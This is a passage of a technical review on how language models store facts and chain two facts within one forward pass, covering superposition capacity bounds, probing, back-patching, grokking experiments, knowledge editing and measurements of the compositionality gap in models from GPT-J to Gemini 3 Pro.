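| Active features from the pair | No others active | One other active | 20 others active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.05 | 2 |
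| One | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

The error is small when one other feature is active. With 20 others active, a pair with only one of its two features present gives the same reading as a complete pair in an otherwise empty input. Inputs must therefore be sparse, and a long prompt that fills the vector with unrelated features could make a model respond to a combination that isn't there.

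To get a bound on the width, let at most $s$ features be active and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest acceptable error. Setting $p = \varepsilon/2s$ keeps the average interference below half of $\varepsilon$. Each pair then needs enough shared neurons for chance variation to stay below the other half, and that number grows only with the logarithm of $m$. In this construction, a width proportional to

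$$\frac{s^3 \log m}{\varepsilon^3}$$

is enough. Adding more features to the vocabulary costs little, but doubling the number that can be active together multiplies the width by about eight.

This calculation assumes that the input features do not overlap, but they must overlap when the residual stream has fewer dimensions than features. A neuron that reads $pm$ features then also picks up about $\sqrt{pm/D}$ from any other active feature, where $D$ is the number of dimensions, so $pm$ has to be well below $D$. At the same time, $p$ can't be much smaller than one over the square root of the width, or pairs would share too few neurons. If the width is about equal to $D$, these two conditions require a width of roughly $m^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 10,000 for a million features.

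According to Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to recover every combination of them. Non-linear methods that exploit sparsity can do this with a nearly linear width. For some families of logical tasks, a network also needs more width to compute every task than a layer needs to store only the results.

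The universal AND doesn't break the limit on storing facts. A random layer makes "Michael Jordan AND sport" as readable as "Michael Jordan AND capital", but it doesn't link either one to basketball. The output weights or a later layer must supply the right link for each of the 100,000 facts, and storing those links takes at least as many bits as before. The random layer does the same job as hashing in the account of athletes' names.

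### What researchers have checked in pretrained models

The best-supported prediction is that a subject's vector contains many of its attributes in linearly readable form. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear probes to five pretrained models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters, using real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. Each probe predicted the output direction of the answer's first token from the vector at the last subject token. They scored the probes by averaging 1 divided by the right answer's rank, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. At the best layer, the score was 0.69 for people and 0.44 for films.

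On a separate set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, the probes for three of the models ranked the right token first in 53 to 55 per cent of cases. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right in 14 to 18 per cent. The information was partly available at the start of the network and was clearest about 75 per cent of the way through, so earlier layers seem to build up much of what the theory puts directly into the embedding.

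These probes show only correlation. The team did not repeat the counterfactual swap or the test with new facts in a pretrained model, so they did not show that a feed-forward layer in such a model works as a selector. They also left open whether the mixtures of attributes in their undersized models explain factual errors in real ones.

The evidence on capacity is less direct. Dugan, Garcia and their co-authors cite studies in which language models stored facts at close to the optimal rate, but at least one of these studies, according to Nichani and colleagues, trained models on synthetic facts. Even for ordinary pretrained models, a number of stored facts that grows with the number of parameters would not show which design they use, because each design can come close to the limit if one also counts the embedding table. Garcia and colleagues list how pretrained models store facts as an open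 question.

The closest evidence for the universal AND comes from Pythia, where feed-forward layers separated a name from its parts more strongly than layers with shuffled weights did. This is consistent with a layer that makes combinations readable, and it also suggests that training favours some combinations, which a purely random construction would not do. None of the studies discussed here tests whether a pretrained layer makes arbitrary pairs readable, or whether errors increase with the number of active features as the calculation predicts.

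## Chaining two facts inside one forward pass

A layer can look up a fact only after the cues for it have reached that layer. In a two-hop question, one of the cues is missing from the prompt. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model needs to know that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The missing cue is Texas, the bridge entity, which is the object of the first fact and the subject of the second.

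A model that reasons in writing can first write "Texas" and then use the word as input for the second lookup. In latent recall, it writes nothing before the answer, so both lookups have to happen in one forward pass through the layers.

The second lookup also depends on cues that appear together, but it has extra conditions. Texas and the request for a capital must both be represented at the same position, early enough that later layers can still supply the fact about Austin. The second lookup also has to work with Texas as its subject, although the first lookup produced Texas as an answer. Researchers disagree about which of these conditions fails when a model gets a two-hop question wrong.

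A model might also answer "Austin" without representing Texas, the bridge between the two facts. Dallas and Austin often appear in the same texts, so "Dallas" could raise the score of "Austin" directly while "capital" raises the scores of all capitals. Added together, these effects could give "Austin" the highest score.

### Replacing Texas with California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing step inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. They used circuit tracing to graph its computation. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the work, the graph for the Dallas prompt shows the model first determining that Dallas is in Texas, then predicting "Austin" from the features for "Texas" and "say a capital".

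The team also tested such graphs by intervening in the model. For this prompt, according to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model answered "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California. The swap should have made no difference if "Austin" had come only from "Dallas" and "capital", without the bridge.

This is good evidence that the model can use an unwritten bridge as a cue. It's weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on the bridge, because the swap both removes the signal for Texas and adds one for California. The added signal could make the model output "Sacramento" even if "Austin" had originally come partly from "Dallas" directly. Removing Texas without adding anything would measure that reliance better.

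The swap doesn't show whether the second step is conjunctive either. Suppose the Texas feature adds 3 to the logits of "Austin", "Houston" and other Texan words, and the capital feature adds 3 to the logits of all capitals. "Austin" then has the highest logit, 6, and after the swap "Sacramento" does, also with 6, even though the features' effects simply add. To calculate the non-linear excess, an experimenter would also have to measure the effects of the Texas and California features without the request for a capital.

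### Too late for the second lookup

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied where in a model each entity first appears. They used questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where John Lennon is the bridge and Yoko Ono the answer. They tested six LLaMA and Pythia models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they compared questions it answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it recalled both facts correctly when tested on them separately.

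They read internal vectors with a method called Patchscopes, which inserts a vector into a second prompt and lets the model continue the text. The second prompt contains short descriptions of entities such as Syria and Samsung. If the model writes "John Lennon", the vector must have contained enough information to identify him.

The team found the bridge at "Imagine" in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, mostly in early layers. When the model was right, they found the answer at "is" in 71 to 86 per cent of cases, mostly in middle or upper layers. LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, shows the pattern most clearly:

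| Average layer of first detection | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Important information moving from "Imagine" to "is" | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Correct answer at "is" | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When the model fails, the bridge appears three layers later than when it succeeds, and information seems to leave "Imagine" before the bridge is there. The final position may therefore read the result of the first lookup before it is ready, or receive it too late to use.

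The comparison has weaknesses, though. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes. The middle row also uses different standards for the two groups. The team detected the movement of information by blocking attention from "is" to "Imagine". The blocked attention counted as important if the model lost a right answer or, for questions it had not answered correctly, if the text changed at all. This looser standard for failures could make the information seem to move earlier.

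Back-patching tests the timing more directly. It saves a vector from a later layer, runs the same prompt again, and inserts the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. The vector then goes through some of the same layers again, which gives the model more steps without new weights. If a model fails because the bridge appears after the layers that could use it, back-patching should help.

Back-patching at "Imagine" produced the right answer for 32 to 66 per cent of the failed questions, depending on the model, and back-patching at "is" did so for 36 to 62 per cent. But a question counted as recovered if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some recoveries could be luck from disturbing the model in many ways. The figures measure how often a helpful pair exists, and using the method in practice would require knowing which pair to choose.

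Luck is a less likely explanation for most of the successful pairs because of where they occurred. In LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching at "is" worked best when the vector came from an upper layer and went into a lower one. At "Imagine", it never worked when the vector went into one of the highest layers, where too few steps remained.

Feed-forward layers seem to matter at the end of the process. In all six models, when the model answered correctly, the answer ranked first at "is" more often in the output of feed-forward layers than in that of attention layers (69 versus 29 per cent in LLaMA 2 13B). But this happened many layers after the answer had become readable, so the feed-forward layers may have amplified the answer instead of looking it up.

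### A second copy of the fact

Back-patching can succeed only if the earlier layers have something that the later ones lack. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, showed how training can produce this difference. They trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts about 2,000 entities, each with 20 relations to other entities. They split these 40,000 facts into a large pool (95 per cent) and a small one (5 per cent).

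The training data included every fact on its own. It also included many two-hop examples, but only ones that combined two facts from the large pool. In this format, the Dallas question would be the three tokens "Dallas", "state" and "capital", followed by "Austin".

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned the training examples almost perfectly but correctly answered at most 9.2 per cent of new two-hop questions from the large pool. Accuracy on these questions became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking. On questions that combined two facts from the small pool, accuracy stayed at zero even after two million steps, although the model knew each fact individually.

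To find out why, the team changed one token at a time, copied the resulting internal vectors into a normal run, and checked whether the answer changed. By layer 5, the trained model had retrieved Texas at the position of "state", while the position of "capital" still held the request. Later layers combined Texas with the request and retrieved Austin.

The upper layers therefore need their own copy of the second fact. Training pushes them to store it only if it appears as the second step of a two-hop example, and the facts in the small pool never do. The model can retrieve the right bridge for these questions, but its upper layers haven't stored the second fact.

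Storing the facts twice takes less space than memorising the two-hop examples. In one version of the experiment, with 273,600 two-hop examples, a model that memorised everything would have to store 313,600 items, while a model with two complete copies of the facts would need only 80,000. Wang and colleagues argue that weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, gradually favours the smaller solution. Consistent with this, stronger weight decay made the model generalise sooner.

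Two other experiments support the explanation. In one, the first four layers shared their weights with the last four, which gave the upper layers access to the same facts, and the model began to answer two-hop questions from the small pool. In the other, the model had to compare two entities, for example by age. It could look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, and it succeeded even with facts it had never seen in a comparison. The difficulty therefore arises when one lookup depends on the result of the other, not whenever the model needs two facts.

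Finding an entity in a model's internal vectors does not prove that the model uses it. The bridge entity was readable in layer 5 from the start of grokking, before it had much influence on the answer. The same caution applies to finding John Lennon in LLaMA's vectors.

Grokking may not always lead to this two-stage process. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) tested transformers with shared weights and reports that a model can grok without using the process, or acquire it without grokking.

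### Texas as an answer and Texas as a subject

Wang and colleagues' hardest questions took both facts from the small pool, so their result doesn't show which of the two caused the failure. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used almost the same set-up but tested all four combinations. They compared an ordinary 8-layer model with a looped one, whose lower and upper halves share weights, so the input passes through the same layers twice.

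| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pool | Large pool | 100% | 100% |
| Small pool | Large pool | Over 80% | 97% |
| Large pool | Small pool | Near 0% | 97% |
| Small pool | Small pool | Near 0% | 84% |

(An appendix gives lower figures for the looped model, about 80 per cent in the second row and 60 per cent in the last.)

Whether the ordinary model can chain two facts depends almost entirely on the second fact. A fact that the model has learned only in isolation can usually serve as the first step but not the second.

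The ordinary model succeeds with an unfamiliar first fact because different facts come to produce the same kind of vector for the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues took an entity's vector from one fact and inserted it into a two-hop question where a different fact had led to the same entity. For instance, they might take the vector for Texas from a fact about Houston and insert it into the question about Dallas. Early in training, this usually made the model answer incorrectly. Later the replacements worked, and accuracy on new two-hop questions rose at about the same time.

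The second step fails because the upper layers haven't learned to combine Texas with "capital". When the model is trained on a single fact, such as "Texas", "capital", "Austin", the lower layers have already retrieved Austin by layer 5, so the upper layers only have to turn it into an output word.

Two tests support this. In the first, a linear map predicted the final vector from the one in layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less accurately for two-hop questions. In the second, the team blocked attention in layers 6 to 8. Cutting the relation off from the subject made little difference for single facts, but cutting the second relation off from the bridge reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero.

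Zhang and colleagues also measured how similarly the models represent an entity as an answer and as a subject. They compared the bridge's vector in layer 5 with its vector in layer 1 when its name is in the input. The cosine similarity was −0.003 in the ordinary model, meaning the vectors were nearly orthogonal, and 0.81 in the looped model.

This difference matters in a key-value memory because if a neuron's key points in the direction of the written "Texas", it won't match a vector at right angles to that direction. The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, though, since the ordinary model has it even when it answers questions from the large pool perfectly. Its upper layers have evidently learned keys that match the later form of the bridge. The mismatch explains why those layers need the extra entries and can't use what the model learned about "Texas" as an input word.

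If the upper layers lack the entries, training should be able to add them. The team fed the internal vectors for an entity and a relation into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the answer for facts in the small pool. They added no two-hop questions about these facts. Accuracy on both failing combinations rose substantially, which is strong evidence that the second lookup was the missing part.

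The looped model needs no such extra training, because sharing weights forces it to represent the bridge in a form that the lower layers can already use. The looped model also worked on natural-language facts from Wikidata. When only the second fact came from the small pool, accuracy was 79 per cent for a GPT-style model and 74 per cent for a Llama-style one. When both facts came from the small pool, accuracy fell to 66 and 62 per cent, respectively.

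The experiments used small models trained on facts in fixed proportions. In ordinary pretraining text, a fact about Texas might appear in many kinds of sentence, some of which could train the upper layers to use it. The experiments show how a model can store both facts and still fail to chain them, but not how often this explains such failures in large models.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

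The experiments with small models imply that the bridge should appear before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Layer-Order Inversion* that in pretrained models it often does not. They tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a benchmark with chains of two to four facts, using questions where the model got both the whole chain and each separate fact right. They used Patchscopes to look for the first bridge at the last subject token and for the final answer at the last token of the question.

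The results for Llama 3 were:

| Facts in the chain | First bridge readable (average layer) | Final answer readable (average layer) | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% |

The percentages cover only questions where both entities were readable at some point, which left 258, 185 and 116 questions. On average, two-hop questions still follow the expected order, so earlier researchers who studied only these could easily have missed the exceptions. GPT-J's averages never reverse. For its four-step questions, the first bridge appeared at layer 5.4 on average and the answer at layer 9.5.

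Patchscopes readings from early layers are also unreliable. Liu and colleagues note that vectors from the first layers can lead to random continuations, which often name countries or cities and may match the answer by accident. Following Biran and colleagues, they insert each vector into every layer of the second prompt and generate three continuations each time. A 32-layer model therefore gets 96 attempts per vector, and only one has to match.

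To reduce the noise, Liu and colleagues kept only the 10% of continuations most similar to the question. The reversal for four-step questions remained, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.8 or 0.2, depending on how they applied the filter. An early match could also come from the relation alone. If a question ends by asking for a continent, a model can name the right one in 96 attempts with little knowledge of the chain.

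Liu and colleagues propose that models recall many possibly relevant facts at once instead of working strictly step by step. In this view, early feed-forward layers recall the facts both at the subject and at the end of the question, and later attention layers extract the answer. This extends Geva and colleagues' account of enrichment and extraction from single facts to chains.

In this account, the probability of the right answer is the sum over several routes. The two main ones are a chain of lookups and direct recall of the final answer from the question. In simplified notation, for a chain of $n$ facts:

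$$P(\text{right answer}) \approx c\,p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n + d\,q$$

Here $c$ and $d$ are the probabilities that the model takes the chain and the direct route, respectively, $p_i$ is the probability that step $i$ of the chain succeeds, and $q$ is the probability that direct recall gives the right answer. If each step has a 0.9 probability of success, a two-step chain succeeds 81 per cent of the time and a four-step chain 66 per cent. So direct recall could matter more in longer chains. The team uses the formula to describe the idea and doesn't estimate its terms.

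To test whether the early recall affects the answer, they ran each question once normally and once with noise added to the subject. They then copied single activations from the noisy run into the normal one. In GPT-J, replacing early activations at the last tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing those at the subject did, especially for longer chains. In Llama 3, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject.

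The proposal is harder to support because the average order reverses only in Llama 3, while early activity at the last tokens has its strong effect only in GPT-J. An answer that is readable early in Llama 3 may therefore contribute little to the model's final answer. GPT-J also answered only 42 of the four-step questions correctly, so its results for the longest chains are less certain.

Biran and colleagues think back-patching gives the second lookup another chance, while Liu and colleagues think it strengthens the early recall of the answer, so back-patching doesn't settle the dispute. The swap in Claude is more informative, because direct recall from "Dallas" wouldn't explain the answer "Sacramento". Models probably use both routes, and even Liu and colleagues treat the step-by-step chain as the most common pattern, at least for short chains.

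### The cost of not writing the bridge down

Storing facts again for the second lookup takes space, and Ravfogel and colleagues have worked out how the cost grows with the length of the chain. In their theory, $N$ subjects have $R$ relations each, every relation pairs subjects with answers at random, and a question chains $k$ facts. They give two designs that answer without written steps and one that writes down every intermediate answer:

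| Design | Layers | Embedding dimension grows as | Feed-forward width grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the feed-forward layers | $k$ | $k + \log N + \log R$ | $NR$ |
| Answers to all chains in the embeddings | $k$ | $R^k \log N + k$ | $R^k \log N$ |
| Written steps | 1 | $R \log N + k$ | $R \log N$ |

In the first design, each layer has a table of all the facts and takes one step along the chain. With 10,000 subjects and 10 relations, each table has 100,000 entries. Wang and colleagues' model partly learned this solution, with a second copy of the facts for the second step.

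The second design avoids these tables by preparing all the answers in advance. The embedding for "Dallas" would contain its state, the capital of its state, the governor of its state, and so on, and the layers would only have to select the right answer. With 10 relations, the embedding would have to hold 100 answers for chains of two facts and 10,000 for chains of four.

A model without written steps therefore pays in wide feed-forward layers or in large embeddings, and both designs also need one layer per step. To show that the choice is hard to avoid, Ravfogel and colleagues count how many different sets of facts a model must be able to distinguish. If the attention and feed-forward weights hold $W$ bits in total and each embedding holds $D$ bits, one of their bounds is

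$$W \ge (R-1)\,N \log_2\frac{N}{e} - ND - RD$$

The first term is roughly the information in the facts, and the other two are the amounts that the subject and relation embeddings can store. For 10,000 subjects and 10 relations, the facts contain about 1.07 million bits. If each embedding stores 50 bits, the weights must store at least 565,000 bits. Once each embedding stores about 107 bits, the bound no longer requires the weights to store any.

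The other bound depends on the length of the chain. For a million subjects, 10 relations and two steps, it imposes no constraint once an embedding holds about 1,600 bits. An embedding of 1,000 16-bit numbers holds 16,000 bits, so the theorem doesn't explain why today's models fail at two-hop questions. It describes how requirements grow with chain length for facts with no pattern a model could exploit, and it sets no minimum number of layers.

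The design with written steps avoids the trade-off because the model can look up the embedding of each intermediate answer. Once it has written "Texas", the embedding table supplies the facts about Texas, and every layer is available to process them, as with any other subject. One layer is enough for a chain of any length, although the embeddings have to grow slightly with $k$.

### When a new fact doesn't carry over

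Editing offers another way to test these explanations. Suppose someone uses ROME, the editing method described earlier, to make a model say that the capital of Texas is Houston. If the model answers the Dallas question by looking up the capital of Texas in the same place, that answer should change to Houston too.

There is evidence that such changes often fail to spread. In 2023, Zhong, Wu and colleagues created MQuAKE to test edits with questions that depend on them indirectly. Wang and colleagues cite it for their claim that models have difficulty propagating updates to their knowledge.

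One possible reason is that ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject's name, and the Dallas question has no token for "Texas". The bridge may reach the edited layer in a different form, emerge only after that layer, or be used directly by upper layers that have their own copy of the old fact.

Timing alone may not be decisive. In GPT-J, Liu and colleagues could read the bridge of a two-hop question at the subject in layer 4 or 5 on average, about where ROME edits this model. So in some questions, the bridge could be present in time for the edited layer and still not match the key.

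An edit to the first fact should carry over more easily. If an edit moves Dallas to California, the edited subject appears in the text of the two-hop question, and every later step can proceed as usual. Zhang and colleagues' small pool provides a controlled version of this comparison because its facts resemble successful edits. The model answers correctly when asked about them directly but has never used them in a chain. These facts worked as the first step in over 80 per cent of cases but almost never as the second. Additional training of the upper layers made them usable as second steps, which suggests that an editor might have to write a fact into two places. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested this by editing a pretrained model, where other copies and routes might exist.

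Liu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from pretrained models. They compared the inputs to feed-forward layers during a multi-step question with the inputs during the matching single-step questions. These inputs were less similar when the model got the multi-step question wrong, and the difference was larger for later steps. In those cases, an edit tied to one pattern of activity could easily fail to take effect. They recommend computing keys from more varied contexts than sentences about the subject, and focusing more on knowledge in the attention layers, which most editing methods don't change.

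Better keys would not help if the model skips the lookup. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models still answered some multi-step questions correctly after researchers had removed the first fact. If a model has learned to go directly from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", editing its stored fact about the capital of Texas does not change the answer it reaches that way.

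## Measuring two-hop recall without written reasoning

A model that gets a two-hop question wrong might not know one of the facts. In 2022, Press, Zhang and colleagues proposed a measure that excludes such cases. Their compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, among those for which it answers both single-fact questions correctly. They found a gap in GPT-3 models, and later models have one too. But its size depends heavily on the choice of questions, and a model can answer some two-hop questions correctly without using the bridge entity.

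### Counting the failures

Let $S$ be the number of questions for which a model gets both single facts and the combined question right, and $F$ the number for which it gets only the combined question wrong. Then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{F}{S + F}$$

Before looking inside their models, Liu and colleagues sorted the MQuAKE questions in this way. Llama 3 8B got everything right for 609 two-hop questions and missed only the combined question for 420, so its gap was 420 out of 1,029, or 41 per cent. For another 301 questions, it missed the combined question and at least one single fact. These don't count towards the gap. The same calculation works for longer chains:

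| Model | Facts in the chain | All right ($S$) | Only the chain wrong ($F$) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 298 | 56% |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 366 | 73% |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 178 | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 420 | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 477 | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 397 | 59% |

Published gaps are not always comparable, because their denominators can differ. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) seems to define the gap as a share of all questions, but its chart of model results shows the gap as a share of the questions for which the model knows every step. For Llama 3 8B, dividing by all 1,330 questions in the three groups would reduce the gap from 41 to 32 per cent.

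The counts also suggest that some right answers don't come from chaining. Liu and colleagues' groups leave out questions where the model gets the combined question right but gets a single-fact question wrong. The groups contain 1,330 two-hop questions for Llama 3 and 1,093 for GPT-J. If both models received the same questions, at least 237 of GPT-J's must have been left out for this reason, about as many as the 233 that count as successes. GPT-J may have guessed, or it may have known the fact but answered the single-fact question wrongly because of its wording.

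Guessing can make the gap look smaller or larger. Suppose a model knows both facts for 1,000 questions and can chain them for 400. If it guesses one in five of the other 600 correctly, it gets 520 right, and the gap looks like 48 per cent instead of 60. But if it correctly guesses a single fact it doesn't know, the question still enters the calculation, and the model will probably fail the combined version, which makes the gap look larger.

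Ambiguous questions tend to make it look larger too. John Lennon married twice, so a model that answers "Cynthia Powell" when asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" has chained two facts correctly. If the answer key contains only Yoko Ono, this counts as a failure. The performer is ambiguous as well, because many other people have recorded the song.

The form of the prompt also matters. Press and colleagues asked full questions, whereas Khandelwal and Pavlick showed the model ten solved examples, such as film titles followed by the director's year of birth, and then a new title, so the model also had to infer the question. With these prompts, the gap for Llama 3 3B ranged from 20 to 100 per cent across tasks.

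They also compared models of different sizes on four tasks with 100 examples each. The gap fell from 72 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39 per cent for the 405-billion-parameter one, but it didn't shrink between 70 and 405 billion. These averages are a rough guide to factual recall, because only two of the tasks involve facts about the world (the capital of the country where a park is located, and the birth year of a book's author). The other two are translating a word's antonym into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

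OpenAI's o4-mini had the smallest gap in this comparison, at 18 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o. However, o4-mini could use up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answered, so its result provides little evidence about latent recall.

### Right answers that bypass the bridge

A model may connect "Imagine" directly with Yoko Ono, just as it may connect Dallas with Austin. Researchers call this a shortcut. Shortcuts make the measured compositionality gap too small, because the test counts a recalled association as chaining facts.

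Some test questions allow even simpler shortcuts. In one of Khandelwal and Pavlick's examples, the model must name the city where the maker of the Toyota Alphard has its headquarters. The answer is Toyota, Japan, so the model can get it right by repeating the first word of the car's name.

Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B to see whether models represent the bridge when they answer correctly. When the model translated an antonym into Spanish, the English antonym was clearly readable in the middle of the computation. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director was not readable at any layer. Patchscopes gave similar results. Most examples showed either a strong signal for the bridge or almost none.

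The signal was weakest for tasks in which adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding brought it close to the right answer's unembedding vector. This relationship accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation between tasks, which suggests that the model sometimes learns to map the first subject directly to the final answer. Accuracy on a task was only weakly related to the strength of the signal, so a high score on two-hop questions is poor evidence that a model has retrieved the bridge entity.

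Shortcuts are difficult to remove from questions about real facts. Biran and colleagues filtered out questions that their models seemed to answer by a shortcut, but *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) points out that such filtering doesn't control which facts occurred together in the training text. Controlling for that properly would require searching the whole training set, which most developers do not publish.

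In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) describe two papers by Yang and colleagues on this problem. The 2024 paper found inconclusive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning, with large differences between kinds of question. The 2025 paper indicated that memorised answers explain most, but not all, of the models' success on such questions. Balesni and colleagues also note that the circuits found in Claude 3.5 Haiku include both real two-hop steps and shortcuts.

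### Teaching models invented facts

Testing models on invented facts ensures that no text from their earlier training has already connected those facts. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional people. For example, the models learned that Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate document, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

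There were 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the training data also contained the combined question, answered both with and without written steps, so the models could learn to chain facts. For the other 243, the training data contained only the single facts, each in 30 wordings.

On these 243 pairs, the models mostly answered well if they could first write down the spouse's name. Without this step, their accuracy was no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the team could also measure the probability of the right city, which was about the same as that of a city taken from a random other question.

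Balesni and colleagues tried two remedies on Llama 3 8B. They trained the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into the layers above, in case the model had stored them in the wrong order, but this didn't help. If order had been the only obstacle, about half of the pairs should have worked anyway by chance. They also rewarded the model for representing the spouse in layer 10, which it learned to do for the training questions but not for new ones. They suspect a mismatch between Hay as an answer and Hay as a subject, like the one later work found in small models.

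The first version of the paper had the title *The Two-Hop Curse*. The revised version is less pessimistic, because it reports three conditions in which models did better than chance:

| Where the two facts come from | Result without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance level |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
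| First invented, second known from pretraining | About 20% correct |

The result for shared documents is weaker evidence of chaining than it may seem. As the team acknowledges, a document that mentions Russ, Hay and Showing trains the model to predict Showing from Russ directly. Invented facts were supposed to rule out this kind of shortcut. When both facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

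The last condition is the most informative. The team trained Llama 3 8B on facts about fictional people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked it about a property of that language, such as its release year. Nadia and the year never appeared together in the training data, so the model could not have memorised the answer.

Across 17 sets of facts, the model recalled the invented facts more than 99 per cent of the time and the real ones about 65 per cent. It answered roughly 30 per cent of the combined questions for which it knew both facts, an estimate that comes from dividing the averages. On MQuAKE, Llama 3 8B answered 59 per cent. Shortcuts may explain part of the difference, but the questions also differ in difficulty.

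This experiment shows that the model can use Scala as an unwritten cue, but not that it does so in two separate steps. Fine-tuning may have given Nadia's vector many of Scala's properties at once, including the year. When asked for a year, the model would then only have to select that property.

### Does a model need practice with each person?

Fine-tuning adds facts to a finished model, which might store them differently from facts learned in pretraining. Karmim and colleagues therefore trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, as well as one friend and one enemy. A two-hop question might ask for the birthday of someone's friend.

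Trained on biographies alone, their GPT-2 models answered about 97 per cent of single-fact questions correctly but only about 1 per cent of two-hop questions. Models with up to 774 million parameters did no better. The team then added text combining two facts for some of the people, and fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about three quarters of those people.

Accuracy on questions about the remaining quarter rose to 76 per cent in the best case. It never exceeded 2 per cent for people who had appeared only in plain biographies, whatever text the team had added about the others. Accuracy on three-hop questions also remained at 1 or 2 per cent for everyone.

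After training only on sentences that named the bridge, the friend, the model correctly answered 2 per cent of two-hop questions about the remaining quarter. It reached 54 per cent after training on ordinary sentences that left the friend unnamed, and 71 per cent with the same facts in a structured data format. The text that left out the bridge resembled the test more closely.

The 76 per cent doesn't necessarily reflect chaining, because the pretraining text had already combined facts about these people and the model may have stored some answers directly. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the added text creates associations for particular people rather than a general ability to combine facts.

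Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can answer two-hop questions about a person only if that person appeared in combined facts during pretraining. This seems too strong, since Llama could answer questions about the invented Nadia. But Nadia's facts led to real things that had appeared in many contexts in Llama's training data, while the people Karmim and colleagues left out of combined facts had only friends who were also left out. Both results fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that success depends mainly on whether training has used the second fact as a second step.

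### Results for frontier models

Newer and larger models do much better on real facts, even when shortcuts are unlikely. In the Redwood Research post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt tested them on questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium's atomic number is 37, so the answer is the 1937 winner, Roger Martin du Gard. Hardly any text will mention him together with rubidium.

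Greenblatt built longer chains in a similar way, from ages at death, American states, chemical elements and award winners. He excluded prizes with several winners because they would have made the questions ambiguous, and he chose questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5 per cent of the time. He also avoided phrases like "17th US president". A model may recognise such a phrase as a name for Andrew Johnson, much as it recognises an athlete from two name tokens, and the two-hop question would then need only a single lookup.

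The models had to answer immediately:

| Model | Released | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 31% (17% without filler) | 7% (5% without filler) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 60% (46% without filler) | 34% (18% without filler) |

All the models were at or near chance on chains of four facts. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4, but Gemini 3 Pro's results make the earlier failures a poor guide to what large models can do. These results don't show the limits of models released since November 2025.

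The percentages are accuracies rather than compositionality gaps. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 got 99.7 per cent of the single facts right and, when it could reason in writing, 96.8 per cent of the full questions. For a model with similar recall of single facts, the gap is roughly 100 per cent minus its accuracy without written reasoning. GPT-4 may have lacked more of the facts, in which case some of its errors were not failures to combine them.

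The filler was a count from 1 to 300 after the question. It contains no information about the answer, but it gives the model more positions at which to process the question before responding. The model still has the same number of layers, so a bridge entity that appears in too late a layer can't go back through the lower layers as it does in back-patching. Filler might instead let the model attempt the lookups at several positions, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. Repeating the question had a similar effect.

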